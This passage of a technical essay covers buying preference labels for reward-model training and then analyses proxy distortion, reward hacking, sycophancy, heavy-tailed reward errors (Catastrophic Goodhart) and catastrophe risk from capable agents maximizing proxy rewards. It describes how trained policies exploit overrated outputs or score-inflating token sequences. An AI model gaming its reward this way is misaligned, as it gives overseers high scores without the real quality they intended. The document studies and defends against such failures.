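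| Purchase for 60,000 dollars | Pairs | Weight per pair | Equivalent panel verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd rating per pair | 60,000 | 0.25 | 15,000 |
| Majority of three crowd ratings | 20,000 | 0.47 | 9,500 |
| Majority of nine crowd ratings | 6,667 | 0.81 | 5,400 |
| One expert rating per pair | 5,000 | 0.81 | 4,050 |

By this measure, an expert label is worth 3.24 crowd labels but costs as much as 12. It is worth more for qualities on which the panel has a strong preference. If the panel chooses answers with a worked example 90% of the time, an expert label is worth 5.7 crowd labels. But if the crowd's errors are independent, it can never be worth more than nine, because a majority of nine crowd ratings is right 95% of the time, as often as an expert. The team therefore has reason to pay 12 dollars for an expert label only where crowd raters tend to make the same error, as they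 do on deductions and credits.

Buying only expert labels would also reduce quality less than the table suggests. If the gain from training grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts, then 4,050 equivalent verdicts give a gain only 7% below that from 15,000. If comparisons carry over poorly between prompts, with $p$ at 0.01 in their formula, the gain is 12% lower. A team might reasonably accept that loss if it suspects widespread shared error but cannot locate it. If it knows which questions are affected, it can buy expert labels for those alone.

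### Where additional pairs should come from

A team can get more pairs by collecting new prompts or by sampling more answers to the prompts it has. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on the error in measuring a policy's average score from $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each. Apart from a constant, the sampling part of the limit is

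$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second. If every answer costs the same and prompts are free, one answer per prompt is best.

Prompts are not free if a model has to process a long document before it can answer. Suppose that processing a prompt costs $c_p$ and writing each answer costs $c_a$. With a fixed budget, the number of prompts is proportional to $1/(c_p + Kc_a)$, and the limit is smallest at

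$$K = \left(\frac{c_p}{c_a}\right)^{2/3}$$

or at one answer, if the formula gives less than one. If processing the prompt costs eight times as much as writing an answer, the developer should sample four answers per prompt. A refined rule takes into account how much scores vary. It sets $K$ to the square root of $c_p/c_a$ times the ratio of the variance within prompts to the variance between them. With the same costs and half as much variance within prompts as between them, it recommends two answers.

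Tang and colleagues derive these rules from theory and do not test them experimentally. The rules are meant for measuring a policy, and some training methods need more answers per prompt. GRPO, for example, needs at least two because it compares answers within a group. Human rating also costs less when raters judge several answers to the same prompt.

Under the same theory, the reward model's average error on the trained policy's outputs is at most its root-mean-square error on the training data times a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data. In the earlier two-answer example, the factor is 1.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 2.1 with the stronger reward, $\beta = 0.25$. A team using the stronger reward therefore needs roughly half the error on the training data to get the same guarantee. It can also lower the factor by collecting some comparisons on outputs closer to those of the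 trained policy. The theory does not determine how many comparisons to buy.

#### Cheap sources with the wrong mix

Some data sources are cheap because they over-represent people or questions that are easy to find. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) shows how to combine them with more expensive sources. In its example, a planner has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index of a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A measurement costs $1 at an urban clinic, where 80% of people are active, and $2 at a rural clinic, where 25% are.

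The planner can correct for the wrong mix by averaging within each group and then weighting the groups by their shares of the population. But a small group gives a noisy average. If group $z$ makes up a share $q_z$ of the population and $p_z$ of a sample of $n$ people, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{\sum_z q_z^2/p_z}$$

| Plan | People measured | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 346 |
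| Rural clinic only | 500 | 500 |
| 152 urban and 424 rural | 576 | 529 |

The mixture in the last row is the best plan, but it does only 6% better than using the rural clinic alone. Using the cheap clinic alone loses 31%. Harding and colleagues prove that, for a large budget, no other combination of sampling plan and estimator has a lower worst-case error. They also extend the approach to training predictive models on reweighted data, but there the proof leaves a gap between the error they can guarantee and the lowest error possible.

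The tax-form team could use this method if self-employed people ask many of the public's questions but few of the questions in the team's cheapest source. The team could also use it to balance raters of different ages or incomes, if their preferences differ. The method assumes that people in the same group give the same answers on average, whichever source they come from. Crowd workers and experts disagree about the same pairs when deductions are confused with credits, so the method cannot correct that confusion.

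### When to rate the same pair again

New pairs have an advantage only when they are cheap to prepare. If preparing a pair costs 1.25 dollars or more on top of the ratings, taking the majority of three ratings gives more value per dollar than a single rating. At 10 dollars a pair, the best number of crowd ratings per pair is about seven. Pairs can be expensive to prepare when experts write the prompts, when an answer takes hours of computation, or when the questions come from a small set of real cases.

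An audit also needs repeated ratings, to separate noise from shared error.

A third use is filtering, in which a team buys two ratings of each pair and discards the pairs on which the raters disagree. If their errors are independent, the raters agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. The remaining labels are worth 0.20 per dollar, compared with 0.25 for single ratings, so filtering wastes some money if the reward model averages errors well. It may still be worthwhile if the model tends to memorize wrong labels, because it cuts their share from 25% to 10%.

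Filtering by agreement makes shared errors more common in the remaining data. With the shared misunderstanding from the audit, every rater is wrong on the same 6.25% of pairs. Raters always agree on these pairs, so filtering removes none of them, and their share of the data rises to 8.9%. A team should correct a known misunderstanding before filtering by agreement.

### Buying better judgments

The cheapest way to improve raters is to tell them what they are getting wrong. The tax-form team could add a paragraph to its instructions on the difference between deductions and credits, with two examples. It could then have nine new workers rate each of the eleven pairs that the audit confirmed the crowd got wrong, which would cost 99 dollars. If the new workers get nearly all of them right, the team can continue with the crowd. If not, it should send such questions to experts.

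#### Direct labels or comparisons

A better judgment can also be of a different kind, such as a grade instead of a comparison. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between direct labels, which give an item's true score, and cheaper preference labels. In the paper's model, two AI systems predict each item's score for free. A preference label costs 1 and identifies the more accurate prediction. A direct label costs $\rho$ and also shows which prediction is closer. The goal is to estimate a statistic, such as the relationship between two features of a text, with as little variance as possible.

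Let $B$ be the amount of variance that preference labels explain beyond the free predictions, and $A$ the further amount that direct labels explain. If a random fraction $\alpha$ of the items get a direct label and a fraction $\gamma$ get a label of either kind, the variance of the best estimate is proportional to

$$\frac{A}{\alpha} + \frac{B}{\gamma} + \text{constant}$$

The first term grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so the buyer always needs some direct labels. Preference labels deserve part of the budget only if

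$$\rho > 1 + \frac{A}{B}$$

Dong and colleagues prove that preference labels are worth buying only if the ratio of a direct label's price to a preference label's price is above a threshold. Below it, the buyer should spend the whole budget on direct labels, because moving money to them from preference labels keeps reducing the variance. If preference labels provide a quarter of the additional information, the threshold is 4, and at a price ratio of 12 the buyer should get about 0.9 preference labels for every direct label. These formulas assume that the buyer chooses items at random and can accurately estimate how much information each kind of label adds.

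The researchers tested a method that uses an initial set of directly labeled items to estimate the best way to divide the budget between direct and preference labels. One test used 5,512 online requests that human raters had scored for politeness. When a direct label cost 100 times as much as a preference label, buying both kinds gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only direct labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. However, the researchers calculated the preference labels from the human scores, so the labels had no errors. They also used price ratios of 20 to 200 in this test, but comparing two answers seldom saves a human rater that much time over grading one.

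The results are about estimating a statistic, not fitting a reward model, but they are still a reason not to choose comparisons just because each one is cheap. A developer should first measure how much each kind of label adds to what an automated judge already predicts.

### Getting careful work from raters

The economic model of employment fits the people who rate a policy's outputs during training, but not the policy itself. Raters choose how carefully to read, their employer cannot observe this directly, and most of them dislike uncertain pay.

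If a rater reads a fraction $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, guessing multiplies $2q-1$ by $\eta$, so each label is worth $\eta^2$ times as much as a careful rater's. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs produces labels worth 36% less. Supervision that adds 6% to the cost of ratings pays for itself if it raises the average $\eta$ by 3%, for example from 0.90 to 0.93.

#### How many checks each method needs

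In the example from the audit, a careful rater and one who guessed on a fifth of the pairs agreed with the expert almost equally often. Telling the two apart with a 10% risk of error either way takes about 4,000 expert verdicts. If the company instead shows raters some pairs twice, about 65 repeats are enough.

Liu and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a rater might label 1,000 pairs a week. If experts have to check several hundred of them, the company may as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

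#### Bonuses and proportional pay

The paper also examines how to base a rater's pay on $n$ checked verdicts. One option is a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and another is a payment proportional to the share of checks passed. It compares each with the ideal contract the company could offer if it could see how carefully the rater worked.

With a bonus, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. With proportional pay it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and no other contract shrinks it faster. Raising the number of checks, $n$, from 100 to 400 reduces the loss to about 44% of its former size with a bonus and 25% with proportional pay.

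Proportional pay does better than a bonus because it rewards every improvement, while a bonus rewards additional care only when the rater might otherwise fall short of the threshold. With more checks, the result depends less on luck, so the rater can safely work closer to the threshold. The rater still risks missing the bonus, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, they could not cut back slightly, and a bonus would work much better.

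The quality of each check matters too. Suppose that a rater passes a check with probability $(1 + c\eta)/2$, where $c$ measures how clearly the check responds to care. The information in one check is then

$$\frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.9 for repeated pairs and 0.2 for expert comparisons. At $\eta = 0.9$, one repeated pair provides as much information as 57 expert comparisons, so with proportional pay the company needs 57 times as many expert comparisons as repeated pairs to get the same result.

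Liu and colleagues support these results with proofs and simulations based on four public preference datasets, but they did not test the contracts on real raters. The rates describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they do not establish which contract is better for a small number of checks. The model also assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would earn full pay for very little work. Paying for consistency could therefore lead raters to replace random guessing with shortcuts, which would cause many of them to make the same errors.

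#### Hidden test questions

A company can catch such shortcuts by mixing in questions to which it already knows the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends questions with clear answers, because a wrong answer to a close question is weak evidence of carelessness. The questions should also look like the ordinary ones, or raters will concentrate only when they recognize a test. The paper suggests using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because raters can find ways around a smaller set.

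One way to find suitable questions is to have a reward model predict the human verdicts and then select the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six public datasets tested, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

They then ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Some raters received hidden questions chosen in this way. Others received a common survey attention check, a question that explicitly tells them what to do, such as select the first option. The researchers compared how accurately raters who got every test question right and raters who got at least one wrong answered the ordinary questions. The difference was larger with the hidden questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. The comparison does not show whether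 a bonus for passing would make careless raters more careful.

Choosing test questions by a reward model's confidence can backfire when the model has learned an error common among raters. The tax-form team's reward model might be most confident about the pairs on which it confuses deductions with credits, and the test would then penalize raters who answer correctly. The researchers recommend having experts review the selected questions. The team can instead use pairs from its audit on which the panel saw a clear difference, including some that show whether raters confuse deductions with credits.

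### Computation for automated judges

A developer can use more computation on a language-model judge by averaging several verdicts or by having the model write a longer analysis before each verdict. Averaging does not remove errors that the verdicts share, and repeated verdicts from one model are likely to share even more of their errors than those of Kohli's nine judges did.

The compute needed for repeated verdicts depends on their length. A model can process the prompt and the two answers once, then produce several short verdicts with little more compute than one would take. If each verdict includes a long analysis, generating that text takes most of the compute, so five verdicts take nearly five times as much as one.

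Longer reasoning can correct mistakes that averaging would repeat, but the gain may look too small to justify the cost. In an invented example, a short verdict is right 84% of the time, and a long analysis is right 88% of the time but costs ten times as much. By the formula for random errors, the long analysis raises the label's weight by only 25%, from 0.46 to 0.58. If new pairs were free and the judge's errors were random, the money would be far better spent on ten times as many short verdicts.

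Neither condition usually holds. Automated verdicts are so cheap that a developer can often label every available pair, and the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the judge would make again. More labels then add little, and greater accuracy is worth paying for. The results in *Checking the Checkers* support the same conclusion for judges whose verdicts train the policy directly.

The tax-form team can test whether a longer analysis is worth using by running both versions of the judge on its 200 audited pairs and checking the pairs on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 20 pairs and the longer analysis is right on 14 of these. Its accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher, but a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 12% of the time by chance, so 200 pairs are enough to confirm only a larger improvement.

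### The tax-form team's purchases

Suppose that the new instructions help but the crowd still gets five of the eleven confirmed pairs wrong. Suppose also that 8% of all pairs concern deductions or credits, and that a cheap automated judge can identify them. The team could then divide its budget as follows:

| Purchase | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Crowd ratings for the audit | 1,800 |
| 36,000 crowd comparisons, one rating per pair | 36,000 |
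| 1,000 expert comparisons on deductions and credits | 12,000 |
| Repeated pairs, hidden questions, the test of the new instructions and the automated sorting | 2,200 |
| Reserve for checks and new comparisons during training | 8,000 |

The label weights determine how many expert comparisons are needed. The crowd comparisons are worth about 9,000 panel verdicts and cover 92% of the subject matter. Covering the other 8% equally well takes the equivalent of about 780 panel verdicts, or about 970 expert comparisons. If 24 workers share the crowd comparisons, the team can afford 65 repeated pairs and 20 hidden questions for each worker.

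The 36,000 comparisons include the pilot's 10,000 crowd comparisons, but the team should discard the 800 or so that concern deductions and credits. That still leaves about 36,000, or 3.6 times as many as in the pilot. By Aouad's rule, the team could then raise the KL budget from 4 to about 5.3 nats, or roughly 540 candidates, instead of the 5.8 nats for 60,000 comparisons. The expert labels also change the reward model, so this is only a starting point, and the team should check it against the panel's verdicts again.

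Combining the two kinds of label creates one more problem. The experts' more consistent verdicts widen the score gaps, so training would push harder on deductions and credits than on other questions. The team can avoid this by including each group's error rate in the fit. If a label is right with probability $q$, the chance that it favors answer A is

$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

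with $q$ set to 95% for the experts. For the crowd, the team should recalculate $q$ from the audit without the questions on deductions and credits, since the overall figure of 75% includes the misunderstanding.

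## What changes when the score is only a proxy for the goal

More ratings and better raters bring a score closer to the verdicts of the tax-form team's expert panel, but they don't correct for a panel that favors answers that sound thorough when the public needs answers it can act on. This mismatch, or distortion, limits how much training on the score can help and makes further precision less valuable.

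### The angle between the score and the goal

In the one-task contract, all effort that raised the score also served the employer. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) studies workers who can raise their score in less useful ways, and describes a performance measure by its distortion as well as its risk. In this kind of model, a worker chooses several kinds of effort, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A unit of effort $i$ adds $f_i$ to the employer's goal and $g_i$ to the score. The angle $\theta$ between the vectors $f$ and $g$ measures the distortion. At an angle of zero, the different efforts add to the score in the same proportions as they add to the goal. At a right angle, raising the score does not advance the goal.

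Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, solves the model for a worker who does not mind risk, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, solve it for one who does. Pay is again a fixed amount plus $b$ times the score, $V$ is the variance of the noise in the score, and $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk. If effort costs the worker $|a|^2/2$, the worker chooses $a = bg$. The employer can change the amount of effort through $b$, but the score fixes its direction. After subtracting the costs of effort and risk, the total value is

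$$b\,(f \cdot g) - \frac{b^2|g|^2}{2} - \frac{r b^2 V}{2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2 + rV}$$

and a total value of $(f \cdot g)^2 / 2(|g|^2 + rV)$. If the employer could choose the efforts directly, the best choice would be $a = f$, worth $|f|^2/2$. Since $f \cdot g = |f||g|\cos\theta$, the contract achieves this share of the best possible value:

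$$\cos^2\theta \times \frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + rV}$$

A score without any noise therefore achieves only $\cos^2\theta$ of what is possible. The table shows the share for $|g| = r = 1$.

| $\cos\theta$ | No noise | $V = 0.25$ | $V = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 51% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |

Removing all the noise from a score with $V = 1$ gains 50 percentage points when the score matches the goal, but only 12.5 when $\cos\theta$ is 0.5. In the second case, an employer would gain more, 19.5 points, by raising $\cos\theta$ to 0.8 and leaving the noise alone. Noise is the bigger problem when $\cos\theta = 0.8$ and $V = 1$, because removing it doubles the value, while removing the distortion (raising $\cos\theta$ to 1) increases the value by 56%.

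Distortion also makes a strong incentive harmful. With $|f| = |g| = 1$ and no noise, the total value is $b\cos\theta - b^2/2$. A rate of $b = 1$ is ideal for a perfect score, but at $\cos\theta = 0.5$ it gives a total value of zero. As $b$ grows, the value rises and then falls, as the gold reward does in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve.

Holmström describes a case at Wells Fargo, a bank that measured its branch managers' sales every day. When the bank raised its targets, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about 2.6 million dollars, but it paid 185 million in penalties.

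A policy in training does not dislike risk or effort, but the result does not depend on risk aversion. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) studies a worker who does not mind risk but cannot receive negative pay, and the employer's profit is still proportional to $\cos^2\theta$. The worker's dislike of effort can stand for anything that gets worse as the policy changes, such as the room an answer has for other content.

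We can also replace the cost of effort with a KL budget. Suppose that the qualities of the reference policy's answers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The exponential tilt moves their averages in the direction of $g$, and with a KL budget of $K$ nats the gold reward rises by

$$|f|\cos\theta\,\sqrt{2K}$$

A score with $\cos\theta = 0.5$ needs four times as much KL divergence as a perfect score to produce the same gain. In this setting, $\cos^2\theta$ is the share of the KL budget that contributes to the gain.

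### When one quality takes effort from another

Gibbons assumes that effort on one task does not make another task harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, let tasks compete for the worker's time. Their example is a teacher whose students take tests of basic skills but not of creative thinking. Let a unit of the measured task be worth $B_1$ and a unit of the unmeasured one $B_2$. Let $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ be the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on it, and $C_{12}$ the rate at which effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other. The best incentive for the measured task is then

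$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + rV\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the employer can measure the second task, even badly, it can reward both tasks. The harder the second task is to measure, the weaker the reward on the first should be.

Suppose a score measures an answer's helpfulness but not its honesty. Let $h$ and $t$ be the changes in helpfulness and honesty from the reference policy, each worth 1 per unit, and let the penalty for these changes be $(h^2 + t^2)/2 + s\,ht$. If $s$ is positive, improving one quality makes the other harder to improve. For example, admitting uncertainty may make an answer seem less helpful. If $s$ is negative, improving one makes the other easier to improve, as when checking a tax rule makes an answer both more useful and more truthful. Training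 rewards only helpfulness, so honesty changes by $-sh$. Without noise, the best reward strength is $1 - s$.

| $s$ | Best $b$ | Change in helpfulness | Change in honesty | Total value | Total value if the score also detects honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | +2 | +1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the qualities compete and the developer uses $b = 1$, honesty falls by 0.67 and the total value is zero. If honesty is also worth twice as much as helpfulness, the best $b$ is zero, no matter how precisely the score measures helpfulness.

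Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion about home repairs. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result assumes the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, a reference policy already gives fairly honest answers before any reward training.

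An employer has other ways to protect unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend restricting the activities that compete with it, or giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A developer could use a strong reward to train one model on math problems with checkable answers and a weaker reward to train another to give advice. Chaigneau (2026) shows in *Misaligned Agents* that firms do best to hire managers who already care more about the poorly measured parts of the job, because the firm can then safely reward the well-measured parts. In AI training, the closest counterpart would be fine-tuning the reference policy on honest answers before rewarding helpfulness.

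### Whether coverage falls as agents get more tools

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI agents. It claims that developers can predict which qualities training will neglect. It also claims that coverage, the share of important qualities that the evaluation can detect, falls toward zero as agents get more tools.

In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers $K$. Quality $i$ has a weight $w_i$ in the goal and, if covered, a weight $r_i$ in the reward. The evaluation drives a share $\lambda$ of the agent's behavior, and the true goal drives the rest. The distortion index compares the weight that the agent gives to a quality with its weight in the goal:

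$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\, r_i/w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the index is 1 for a quality with the right reward weight, 2 for one with three times that weight, and 0.5 for one the evaluation misses. A developer can estimate $r_i$ by changing one quality of an answer at a time and recording how the score changes. The paper uses the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It argues that raters give pleasing answers too much weight.

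A high index is a useful warning, but the paper's cut-off is wrong. The paper states that the agent neglects any covered quality whose index is below 1. Because total effort is fixed, neglect depends instead on how a quality's index compares with the others. If two equally important qualities have indexes of 0.95 and 0.5, the agent gives the first too much effort even though its index is below 1. The developer must also list the qualities in advance, so the index gives no warning about a quality nobody thought of.

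The claim about tools comes from counting. The paper assumes that each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate and that a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs of tools each add another, so $T$ tools bring at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities. Suppose that every pair adds one and the developer can afford five checks per tool. With 10 tools, 50 checks cover 91% of 55 qualities. With 40 tools, 200 checks cover 24% of 820. Coverage keeps falling toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

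The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every pair of tools as equally important. If a few combinations cause most of the harm, a modest number of checks can cover most of that harm. The paper also assumes that any single overall score covers only one quality, but in Baker's model, a single score has no distortion if it weights every quality in the right proportion.

The paper then concludes that distortion grows as coverage falls, citing an earlier proposition that proves only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion. We can test this conclusion in the paper's own model. Suppose that all qualities matter equally, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The table gives the loss of value compared with the best division of effort, under two assumptions about the reward weights.

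| Coverage | Loss if each covered quality keeps its correct weight | Loss if a fixed total weight moves to the covered qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the weight on each measured quality stays the same, the loss is greatest when coverage is one third and almost disappears at 1%, because rewarding very few qualities draws little effort away from the others. The paper's conclusion holds when the total weight stays fixed and is spread over fewer qualities. Rescaling a narrow score to a fixed variance, as many developers do, moves training toward this case. Falling coverage is therefore a danger, but the developer can limit that danger by giving a narrow score less weight.

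The paper also claims that better coverage and a model that has better absorbed the goal reinforce each other. It offers an intuition for this but no proof, and the inequality it states implies the opposite, that coverage helps most when the model has absorbed the goal least. The paper reports no experiments but proposes a useful one that would give the same model more and more tools and measure the qualities its evaluation leaves out.

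### Why correlation with the goal is not enough

Developers often trust a score because it correlates with quality on the outputs they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's. In one of its examples, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate in ordinary human driving, but a policy optimized for speed earned less true reward than human drivers do.

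A measure can also correlate with the goal because outside influences affect both. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because of the business cycle. Paying managers for earnings can still lead them to neglect long-term work. A measure is valuable if rewarding it leads to valuable actions, and a correlation in past data does not establish this.

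*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. Training with a KL penalty favors answers with a high weighted sum of the two, whichever part the score comes from. The paper shows that this can make acceptable answers rarer even though the reward appeared predictive in training.

In an invented example, 30% of the reference policy's answers are good, and the reward model scores them 1. Another 69% are ordinary bad answers, which it scores 0. The remaining 1% are unusual bad answers, which it scores 5. Across all these answers, the score has a correlation of 0.65 with whether the answer is good.

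| KL coefficient $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Good answers | Overrated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 35% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 38% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.66 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.48 | 1% | 99% |

A weak reward helps because good answers are common and the overrated ones are still rare. At $\beta = 1$, the policy is already worse than the reference, which meets the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. A random sample of 100 answers from the reference policy would contain no overrated answers 37% of the time, so a developer could easily miss the problem before training.

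### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

In this example, the KL divergence gives some warning, because the policy moves a long way from the reference before becoming much worse. But if the errors in the score can be extreme enough, even a very small KL divergence allows a large gain in score without any gain in quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, trace this to heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, which has light tails, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they are not rare enough to offset their size.

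Suppose the reference policy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ of 1 or more. A policy can raise its average score by making scores above some threshold slightly more common and otherwise behaving the same. Each policy in the table raises the average score by about 20 points.

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it after training | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain at this divergence for a normal score with standard deviation 1 |
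|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 0.02 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence approaches zero, but the gain in score stays the same. At high thresholds, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so their average gold rewards are also nearly equal, provided the gold reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, no matter how large the desired gain or how small the permitted divergence.

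They also prove that if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, lowering the KL coefficient toward zero raises the gold reward without limit. When the tails are heavy, similar problems arise without a KL penalty. For example, if a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and the error has a much heavier tail than the gold reward, raising the threshold eventually brings the average gold reward back to that of a random answer.

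The theorem does not imply that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case quality may still improve. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. On 16,000 outputs from a chat model, for example, one reward model's scores were roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its outputs would be about 13 nats from the reference policy and gain only about 0.02 points. Both reward models are now old. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the researchers say the independence assumption appears to fail in practice.

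*Correlated Proxies* proposes penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each situation, instead of changes in its individual actions. This could help with agents, since a small change in one action can lead to very different situations later. Kwa and colleagues point out that this penalty is still weak against heavy-tailed errors in the reward if it uses KL divergence.

The simplest protection is to limit the score. If every score lies between 0 and $B$, the exponential tilt can make an answer at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as probable. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that bounding the score reduced reward hacking when they used reward models to steer a model's outputs. They also prove that, if the original score is accurate, the best bounded reward gives $B$ to every answer that scores above a threshold for that prompt and 0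 to the rest. But a limit does not correct a score that favors the wrong answers. For example, pass-or-fail tests have bounded scores, but a model can still learn to pass them without solving the task.

### Very large sets of possible outcomes

Agents that act in the world can produce many more kinds of outcomes than anyone can evaluate. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Under their conditions, which include a large set of possible outcomes, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough.

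They define a catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two agents. In this model, an agent can do great harm only if it is competent.

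The designer would have to supply a very large amount of information about the true reward to make the proxy safe. Marklund and colleagues measure this information in bits, and each comparison provides at most one bit. If errors are random, a crowd worker's verdict that matches the panel 75% of the time provides at most 0.19 bits about the panel's preference, and an expert's provides at most 0.71. The tax-form team's 36,000 crowd comparisons and 1,000 expert ones therefore provide at most about 7,500 bits. Pretraining text is another source of information about what people value.

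The result assumes that the agent maximizes the proxy exactly, over every possible policy, and that the designer never revises the reward, so it does not describe a chatbot that stays within a few nats of its reference policy. The paper also argues that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This argument gives developers a reason to limit optimization more strictly when an agent can affect more of the world, because the number of possible outcomes may grow faster than developers can add comparisons.

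### What to buy first

These results suggest that a developer who plans to use a strong reward should find the qualities the score misses before measuring the others more exactly. Even a rough measure of a missing quality can help a great deal. If helpfulness and honesty matter equally and the score measures only helpfulness, $\cos^2\theta$ is 50%. Adding honesty at either half or double its proper weight raises it to 90%. The developer should next look for answers with scores that are far too high and limit those scores. More precision comes last, and the reward should stay weak until then.

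The main objection is that measured and unmeasured qualities often improve together. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a stronger reward in that case, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* acknowledges that effort on one quality can improve related, unmeasured ones. We can test the objection in the example of helpfulness and honesty by adding noise to the measure of helpfulness, with $rV = 1$, where $rV$ stands for the harm from noise, however the noise causes it.

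| Relationship between the qualities | Value of removing the noise | Value of also measuring honesty |
|---|---|---|
| They compete ($s = 0.5$) | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Independent ($s = 0$) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| They support each other ($s = -0.5$) | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| They support each other, and honesty matters half as much | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Measuring honesty is worth more than four times as much as removing the noise when the qualities compete, but only 1.4 times as much when they support each other. If they support each other and honesty also matters less, removing the noise is worth more than measuring honesty. The example favors coverage by assuming that the developer can measure honesty perfectly. Which improvement should come first therefore depends on how the qualities interact and what each improvement requires.

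The objection is most persuasive when the reward is weak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes high proxy rewards as a sign of real quality early in training, before optimization leads to unfamiliar outputs for which the score is unreliable. A developer who plans to keep the model close to the reference policy has a better case for improving precision first.

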